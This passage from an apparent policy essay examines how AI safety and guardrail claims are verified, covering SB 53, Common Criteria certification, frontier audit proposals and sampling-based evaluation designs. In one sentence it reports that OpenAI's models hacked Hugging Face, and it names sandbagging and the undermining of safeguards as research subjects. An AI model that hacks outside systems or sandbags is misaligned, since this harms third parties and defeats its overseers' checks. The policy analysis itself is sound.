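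This loss of information is small and easy to fix. With 3,000 attacks, the vendor could safely advertise about 89%. The regulator could also treat a claim as false only if the result was too low for chance to explain. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 gives similar leeway to statements about catastrophic risk.

Vague claims cause the larger loss. A vendor that advertises "industry-leading protection" faces almost no risk from the same test, because nobody can say which result would make the phrase false. If buyers respond nearly as well to the phrase as to a number, the vendor will choose the phrase. Similarly, a developer's lawyers might advise its researchers not to discuss catastrophic risk in interviews, because an offhand remark would bring little benefit and could later look misleading.

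If developers had to report every serious incident, the public would learn more about bad results. But people would take a year without a report to mean the year had gone well, so honest developers might have less reason to publish evidence of their good results.

Companies also disclose more bad news than simple models predict, according to research on company forecasts that Smith cites. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. OpenAI's cautious cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra fits this account.

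### What developers changed in their frameworks

If penalties make developers promise less, their frameworks should become narrower or vaguer as enforcement approaches. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks in ways that could fit this pattern.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to the company's usage rules and other policies. OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to acknowledge any such change publicly. The revision was more informative in other respects, because it set out criteria for deciding which risks to track and named sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as subjects for research.

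Anthropic narrowed a security commitment in May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4. Under the revised wording, the protections it was about to activate did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that process a model's weights. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, weakening its promises about conduct but strengthening those about disclosure. It gave up its pledge to hold back models unless adequate safeguards were ready, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some circumstances.

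The dates are poor evidence that SB 53 caused these changes. California's governor signed the law in September 2025, after OpenAI's revision and the first of Anthropic's. Only Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came after the law was in force, and Anthropic justified it on other grounds, arguing that a developer that paused alone would not make the world safer if less careful competitors carried on. Legal caution may have played a part, but competitive pressure could have produced the rewrite without any law. OpenAI's clause about other developers also points to competition.

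A better test would compare companies covered by the law with similar ones below the revenue threshold. Researchers could count the definite commitments in each company's framework before and after the law took effect, without knowing which version they were reading. If covered companies had dropped 20% of their definite commitments and the others 15%, the law would plausibly explain about 5 percentage points of the drop. But there are so few frontier developers that one company's rewrite could change the result.

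The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers on how much they disclose, raises the same problem. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index describes this as a retreat from disclosure, but some of the fall may come from a harder test and a different group of companies, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the index covers much that has little to do with safety claims, such as training data.

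IBM scored 95 on the index, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. If buyers assumed the worst when companies withheld information, IBM's rivals should have hurried to catch up. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index finished in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid embarrassingly low scores but have little incentive to lead.

### When verified claims reward developers for saying more

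Penalties can also encourage disclosure by making honest claims more valuable. Suppose every vendor of AI detectors advertises 95% accuracy, but only half deliver it and the rest manage 55%. Buyers who cannot tell them apart should expect 75% from each. If tests and penalties drive out the false claims, buyers can believe an honest vendor's 95%, which is 20 points more than they would have expected before. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made this argument about Workado, saying that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers.

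The effect is strongest when verification is cheap. In the earlier example, only developers above 2*c* disclose, so 40% keep quiet if verification costs 0.2 and 10% if it costs 0.05. When a laboratory pays for its own tests, as SecureIQLab does in its comparison, it lowers the cost to vendors, who may then make claims they would not have paid to prove.

Developers that already disclose a lot may want stricter rules for everyone. In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before, according to Fortune (2026). An expert quoted in the article thought stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The call came a month after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company also had its reputation to repair. OpenAI may have had all three motives, and the public might benefit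 from the disclosures whichever was strongest.

This argument works for claims that someone can verify. A vendor can prove that its product blocks a certain share of a set of attacks much more easily than it can prove that the product will resist next year's attacks. Grossman's solution to this kind of problem is a warranty. Car buyers cannot easily check how well a car was built, but they can see whether it breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, they should suspect that it knows about problems they can't see. A guardrail vendor could similarly promise to compensate customers whose data leak through its product, and the same promise would be expensive for a vendor with a weak product.

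In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. The chance of a leak also depends on how the customer configures the guardrail, which documents they connect to it and how many attackers they attract. A vendor with an excellent product might therefore refuse to offer a full warranty, and buyers would be wrong to infer from the refusal that the product is poor. A full warranty would compensate the hospital that bought the guardrail, but patients whose records leaked would get nothing unless the contract or the law gave them their own claim.

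## Combining a required minimum with tests of claims

A hospital that cannot get a full warranty from a guardrail vendor might look for an independent certificate instead. Governments have bought security products this way for decades, mainly through the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of hardware and software. Officials created it in the 1990s by merging American, Canadian and European standards. It uses one kind of document for what a vendor claims and another for what buyers require, so it is the longest-running trial so far of combining a required minimum with tests of claims.

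### The vendor's document and the buyers' document

A vendor that wants a certificate writes a **Security Target**, which identifies the exact version and configuration of the product, lists the security functions the vendor claims for it, and explains how the product provides them. The standard includes a catalogue of functions to choose from, so two vendors that pick the same entry are making much the same claim. AI developers have no such catalogue, which is one reason two "robustness claims" can mean different things.

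A **Protection Profile** is a list of requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls or operating systems. Buyers, or experts working with them, write it without reference to any one vendor's product. If a vendor states in its Security Target that its product conforms to a profile, the laboratory must check that it does. An evaluation against a Security Target alone is claim-relative, but adding a Protection Profile also makes it fixed-standard, at least for the requirements in the profile.

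The vendor chooses and pays a laboratory. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In the United States this body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs. According to NIAP's *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), 31 countries recognize Common Criteria evaluations, so a vendor can often have a product evaluated once and sell it worldwide.

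Certificates traditionally carried an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked the vendor's claims, but not what the claims were. *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* by Shapiro gives the example of a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. A vendor could build software that very reliably paints the screen red and get it certified at EAL4.

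### Windows 2000 and the non-hostile users

In October 2002, Microsoft obtained an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 after an evaluation that took more than two years. The system conformed to the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), a profile for operating systems that the agency had derived from requirements published in 1985.

The profile was meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for protecting against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past the system's security. The NSA wrote that it was not intended to protect against determined, well-funded attackers. The profile also rested on the assumption that any other computer the system communicated with was under the same management, which rules out most of the internet.

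The profile required EAL3, and Microsoft also had the laboratory evaluate functions that it did not demand, such as virtual private networks and single sign-on. The certificate therefore combined a required minimum with tests of further claims. But RCPmag's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) lists several functions that the evaluators left out, including email services, web-based applications and the firewall, which were some of the parts most exposed to outside attackers.

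Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, translated the profile's assumptions into advice to customers not to connect the system to the internet, run email, or install software from anyone they couldn't trust completely. He thought the requirements were so weak that checking them thoroughly was hardly worthwhile. He was developing a rival operating system, but he acknowledged that the profile was the most complete standard one available and that commercial Unix systems were no better.

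Defenders replied that critics were faulting the certificate for lacking something nobody had promised. Microsoft (2002) had said that certified products could still have vulnerabilities. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, agreed that the profile was inadequate for a computer on the internet, but asked who had ever claimed otherwise. He argued that customers should read the Security Target instead of comparing products by their assurance levels. RCPmag called Windows 2000 "securable" because the certificate applied only to a system that customers had patched and configured as the documents specified.

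The phrase "non-hostile" can also mislead. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) describes a "relatively benign environment" but adds that users might try to bypass the system's controls. The profile itself refers to a "moderate" level of risk. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) called the word "moderate" unfortunate and blamed a kind of grade inflation among Common Criteria experts, who worried that people would think security assurance was impossibly difficult.

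The two sides also disagreed about how much the evaluators had checked. Shapiro wrote that they inspected essentially none of the code at EAL4. Jarvis pointed out that the official method required them to examine a sample, but it left the size of the sample to their judgment, so we can't tell from the method how much of Windows they read. The Windows evaluators did test the product. They installed five configurations, ran Microsoft's automated tests on each, and wrote further tests for areas they thought Microsoft had covered poorly. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, was therefore too harsh in this case when he said of the whole scheme in GCN (2007) that it was "testing the paperwork".

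The product met the required minimum and the laboratory confirmed Microsoft's extra claims, so both parts of the design worked as intended. But the minimum was written for a closed office network, and many customers were connecting their computers to the internet. Testing more of Microsoft's claims could not fix this, because Microsoft did not have to claim that its product could resist the attackers its customers would face.

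### Why the United States stopped accepting extra claims

Vendors could also narrow an evaluation after it had started. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that if a laboratory discovered a flaw in a security feature, the vendor could remove that feature from the evaluation and had to fix only the flaws in the features that remained. This works the same way as dropping a weak domain from a guardrail's documentation, except that the vendor could do it after seeing the result.

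The scheme still did some good. NIAP officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and 15 of 18 federal agencies reported benefits from using evaluated products. But nobody had measured whether the scheme worked, partly because confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories made data on flaws hard to collect.

Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* reports that officials concluded two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what they decided to measure. Shapiro told GCN that some vendors who didn't get what they wanted from one evaluator went to another.

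By 2013, the US scheme had stopped accepting evaluations against a Security Target alone. Arnold and Compton (2013), in *Exact Conformance*, describe three ways in which a Security Target can relate to a profile:

- **Demonstrable conformance:** the vendor shows that its product solves the same general security problem, even if it uses different requirements.
- **Strict conformance:** the vendor must include every requirement in the profile and may add its own.
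- **Exact conformance:** the vendor must include the profile's requirements and may add only options that the profile lists.

Strict conformance combines a required minimum with tests of further claims. The United States replaced it with exact conformance, which is close to a pure fixed standard. CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), the official rules for exact conformance, explain that it limits evaluations to requirements the profile's authors have chosen and agreed on. The authors can write a test for each requirement, including the optional ones. A claim a vendor invents has no agreed test, so two laboratories may check it differently.

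This approach made certification less flexible. A vendor cannot have a new protection certified until the profile covers it, and a new type of product has to wait for a profile. Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* asked for faster work on profiles for the products customers needed. In atsec's *Vendor Viewpoints (from a Lab)* (2013), one vendor complained that it could not predict the requirements well enough to plan its development. Another was getting two certificates for one product, because one country's scheme required exact compliance and another's let the product exceed the profile.

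It is harder to say how much delay exact conformance caused. NIAP says evaluations based on profiles are faster and cheaper, but its brochure includes no figures. Delays were already serious under the old rules. In GAO's survey, ten agencies found that the products on the approved list were not the latest versions, and seven could not find products they needed on the list.

Later CCDB rules restored some flexibility by letting a profile include two kinds of optional requirement. A vendor can choose whether to meet an elective requirement, but must meet a conditional one if the product has the function in question. In February 2025, NIAP closed a loophole by also requiring an evaluation to cover a product's "core functionality", meaning the primary purpose for which the vendor markets it. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* gives the example of a product with wireless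 networking, whose vendor might have to explain why the evaluation leaves out the wireless requirements. A vendor's advertising can therefore increase the number of requirements its product must meet.

NIAP can impose all this because federal policy requires commercial security products bought to protect national security systems to comply with its program. A vendor can ignore a profile, but it then loses those sales.

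### An audit that checks claims and applies standards

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed an audit of frontier AI developers that combines the two approaches. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, with access to non-public information for both.

The audits would focus on four categories of risk:

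- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behavior, such as a model pursuing the wrong goal;
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data;
- social effects, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm.

In each category, the auditor would compare the developer's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. A developer that left addiction out of its safety framework could still expect an auditor to look for it. The auditor would also examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

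The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's word, and takes in more of the company's risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
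- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Unlike the EAL levels, these levels depend partly on scope, because auditors examine more of the company at the higher ones. But customers could misread "AAL-2" the way they misread "EAL4". Brundage and colleagues allow an individual audit to focus on particular domains, provided that the whole system of audits covers everything. A company could then get an AAL-2 audit of its information security and advertise the level, even if nobody had audited its models' social effects. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope as well as its level, and the company would need to give both wherever it quotes the result.

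The auditor's power over scope matters just as much. Under the proposal, auditors could adjust the scope as problems emerged, and standard contract terms would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Without such a body, an auditor that insisted on testing a domain where the results could embarrass the company might lose the contract to one that didn't, a problem Shapiro described with Common Criteria laboratories.

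Some of the proposal's many authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from it. But they openly acknowledge its main gap, writing that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against and that companies need strong incentives to comply. An auditor testing for addiction to a chatbot, for example, will find few agreed thresholds for what counts as too much.

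### Six companies, and auditors without a common standard

That gap became a practical problem in the autumn. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which AI companies promised to monitor risks, establish internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord had no dates. Stan reports that the six companies have since agreed to these:

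| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

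The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies could therefore hire auditors a month before having standards for them to apply. Until those standards exist, an auditor has three main options.

The easiest option is to use the company's existing safety framework and system cards. The auditor could start at once, and California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But this would be a claim-relative evaluation, so it would miss whatever the framework omits. A second option, if the contract allows it, is to borrow an outside list, such as the four risks in the European code or the four categories proposed by Brundage and colleagues. The third is to spend January preparing, for example by arranging access to models and interviewing staff, and test nothing until the standards arrive.

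A month's wait would do little harm in itself. Setting the audit's scope before the standards could do more harm, because a company might agree on the scope in December and then write its standards to match. It might also ask its new auditor to help draft the standards. An experienced auditor would probably improve them, but would later be judging its own work.

Waiting also may not produce a common minimum. The commitment is for each of the six companies to have "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each may write its own. If so, an auditor who applied only those standards could establish that a company had followed them, but not that they were high enough or covered the same risks as a competitor's.

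In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, Desai (2026) raises the related objection that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that if an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, customers may mistake a favorable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

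Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and independent quality reviews, which would suit an established firm better than a new competitor. Her objection is still a good one, but qualifications and independence alone would not solve the problem of scope. An independent auditor with excellent staff could examine a company's cybersecurity controls, report honestly that they work, and never look at manipulation because the contract didn't mention it.

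### Four designs for products A and B

The two invented guardrails from earlier help compare ways of combining the approaches. Product A claims to protect only input, where it scores 90, but it would score 20 on output and 0 on retrieval if tested. Product B claims to protect all three and scores 85 on input, 70 on output and 40 on retrieval. The full list has 24 equally weighted scenarios, with 8 for input, 13 for output and 3 for retrieval.

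The table shows what a buyer would see under four designs. The second assumes a required score of at least 50 on both input and output. The fourth assumes that the laboratory picks four of A's unclaimed scenarios at random.

| Design | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Publish coverage beside the score | 90, with coverage of 33% | 71.25, with coverage of 100% |
| Require a minimum and test further claims | Fails on output | Passes, with a separate score of 40 on retrieval |
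| Make the developer justify each exclusion | 90, with reasons for omitting output and retrieval | 71.25, with nothing to justify |
| Sample unclaimed domains at random | Estimated overall score between 33.3 and 43.3 | 71.25 |

#### Publishing coverage

Printing coverage beside the score makes the score harder to misread and exposes a vendor that withdraws a weak claim. Coverage takes almost no work to calculate once someone has written the full list and its weights.

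The laboratory can impose this rule in its own reports. Imposing it on advertisements is harder, because the vendor writes them. A laboratory that sells the right to use its results in marketing, as SecureIQLab does, could make including the coverage figure a condition of the license. A frontier developer's system card would include the figure only if a regulator required it or the developer volunteered it.

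Even with the coverage figure, a buyer can't tell which product is better, because A's score on the full list could be higher or lower than B's.

#### A required minimum, with further claims on top

A required minimum helps protect people who never chose the product from harmful omissions in a vendor's claims. A's vendor cannot avoid the output tests by making no claims about output, so a hospital that buys only certified products will not rely on A alone to keep medical records out of a chatbot's answers. B's vendor can still have its retrieval filter tested and earn credit for it. Exact conformance would forbid this unless the profile listed retrieval as an option.

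Publishing results on the required minimum separately from results on further claims would avoid some of the confusion over Windows 2000. Buyers could compare products on the minimum, where the laboratory used the same tests for every product, and treat results on further claims as less comparable.

The pass mark needs to be set carefully, because if the minimum also required 50 on retrieval, both products would fail, and a buyer who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which was better. It would help to borrow a rule from the Common Criteria and make retrieval compulsory only for guardrails that vendors sell for chatbots that look up documents.

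A minimum can also be unfair to products that work well together. Product C, an invented example, protects only output and scores 95 there, so it would fail on input. A and C together would pass easily, with 90 on input and 95 on output, if neither interfered with the other. The minimum should therefore apply to the buyer's complete system, and a laboratory should be able to certify A as one component of that system.

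This design takes more work than publishing coverage, because the laboratory has to run 21 scenarios on A instead of 8 and someone must keep the list up to date. It also needs the most authority, because a laboratory can announce a minimum but can't stop a vendor that fails from selling its product. A legislature or a buyer as large as the US government can. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public purchasing, with stricter ones for fields such as health and defense.

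Buyers who use their purchasing power to set requirements, though, write them for their own circumstances. NSA's profile assumed locked rooms and a single management, which Microsoft's other customers did not have. Patients and other bystanders would need to help write the required minimum.

#### Justifying each exclusion

Requiring developers to explain what their claims leave out helps clarify why something was omitted. A's vendor might say that its product never receives the documents a chatbot looks up. A laboratory can check this by examining how the product connects to the application and, if it is true, mark retrieval "not applicable". For output, the vendor might say that its customers use another filter. The laboratory can't confirm that for every customer, but it can make installing a separate output filter a condition of use.

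The most useful question to ask a developer is whether it has tested its system in the excluded domain. Normally, a developer with a bad result can appear never to have run the test. If it has to answer, it must either admit that it has an unpublished result or make a false statement, which a regulator such as the FTC could treat as deceptive.

This design requires little extra testing but a lot of reading and writing. Laboratory officials told GAO that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the documents for a Common Criteria evaluation. Developers may also learn to reuse reasons that nobody can check, such as "outside the intended use". The design therefore works only if someone can reject a bad reason. NIAP can do so because vendors need its certificate, and a laboratory could withhold its report. An auditor that a frontier developer has hired and can replace has less power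 to do so.

Some exclusions would easily pass an audit. For example, when OpenAI skipped some biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, it gave a reason based on other test scores, which an auditor could check. But a reason such as "We don't consider manipulation a severe risk" is a judgment, and the auditor would need a standard to overrule it.

#### Sampling unclaimed domains

Random sampling addresses deliberate narrowing. The vendor fixes its claims first, and then the laboratory draws a few scenarios from the rest of the list. It estimates the overall score with the earlier formula, replacing the unknown average *U* with the average of the sample, *Û*:

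estimated score = *c* × *R* + (1 − *c*) × *Û*

Suppose A scores exactly 20 on every output scenario. If all four sampled scenarios concern output, *Û* is 20 and A's estimated score is 43.3. If three of them concern retrieval, *Û* is 5 and the estimate is 33.3. A's true score is 40.8. Even with the luckiest draw, A is far behind B, so a buyer who wants only one product can choose after four extra scenarios. The laboratory runs 12 scenarios on A, half the full list.

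Withdrawing a claim no longer helps the vendor on average. If B's vendor dropped retrieval, the average over its claimed domains would rise to 75.7, but one sampled retrieval scenario with a score of 40 would bring the estimate back to 71.25. This holds for any set of claims because, over many draws, the average of a random sample equals the average of all the scenarios the laboratory could have drawn.

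A sample can still miss something important. The chance that none of the four scenarios drawn for A concerns retrieval is:

(13 × 12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.39

So the laboratory would fail to discover that A has no retrieval protection about 39% of the time. That may be acceptable for a modest risk, but a test of whether a system helps with biological weapons should be compulsory.

The laboratory also needs the right to test what the developer did not offer. It can buy a copy of a guardrail sold on the open market, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased frontier model, so that right has to be in the auditor's contract or in law. Some domains also need specialists and secure facilities, which an auditor can't arrange in the last week before a release. Surprise tests of frontier models would therefore have to be mostly quick ones, such as short sets of benchmark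 questions, and the contract would have to allow time for a fuller investigation if the results look bad.
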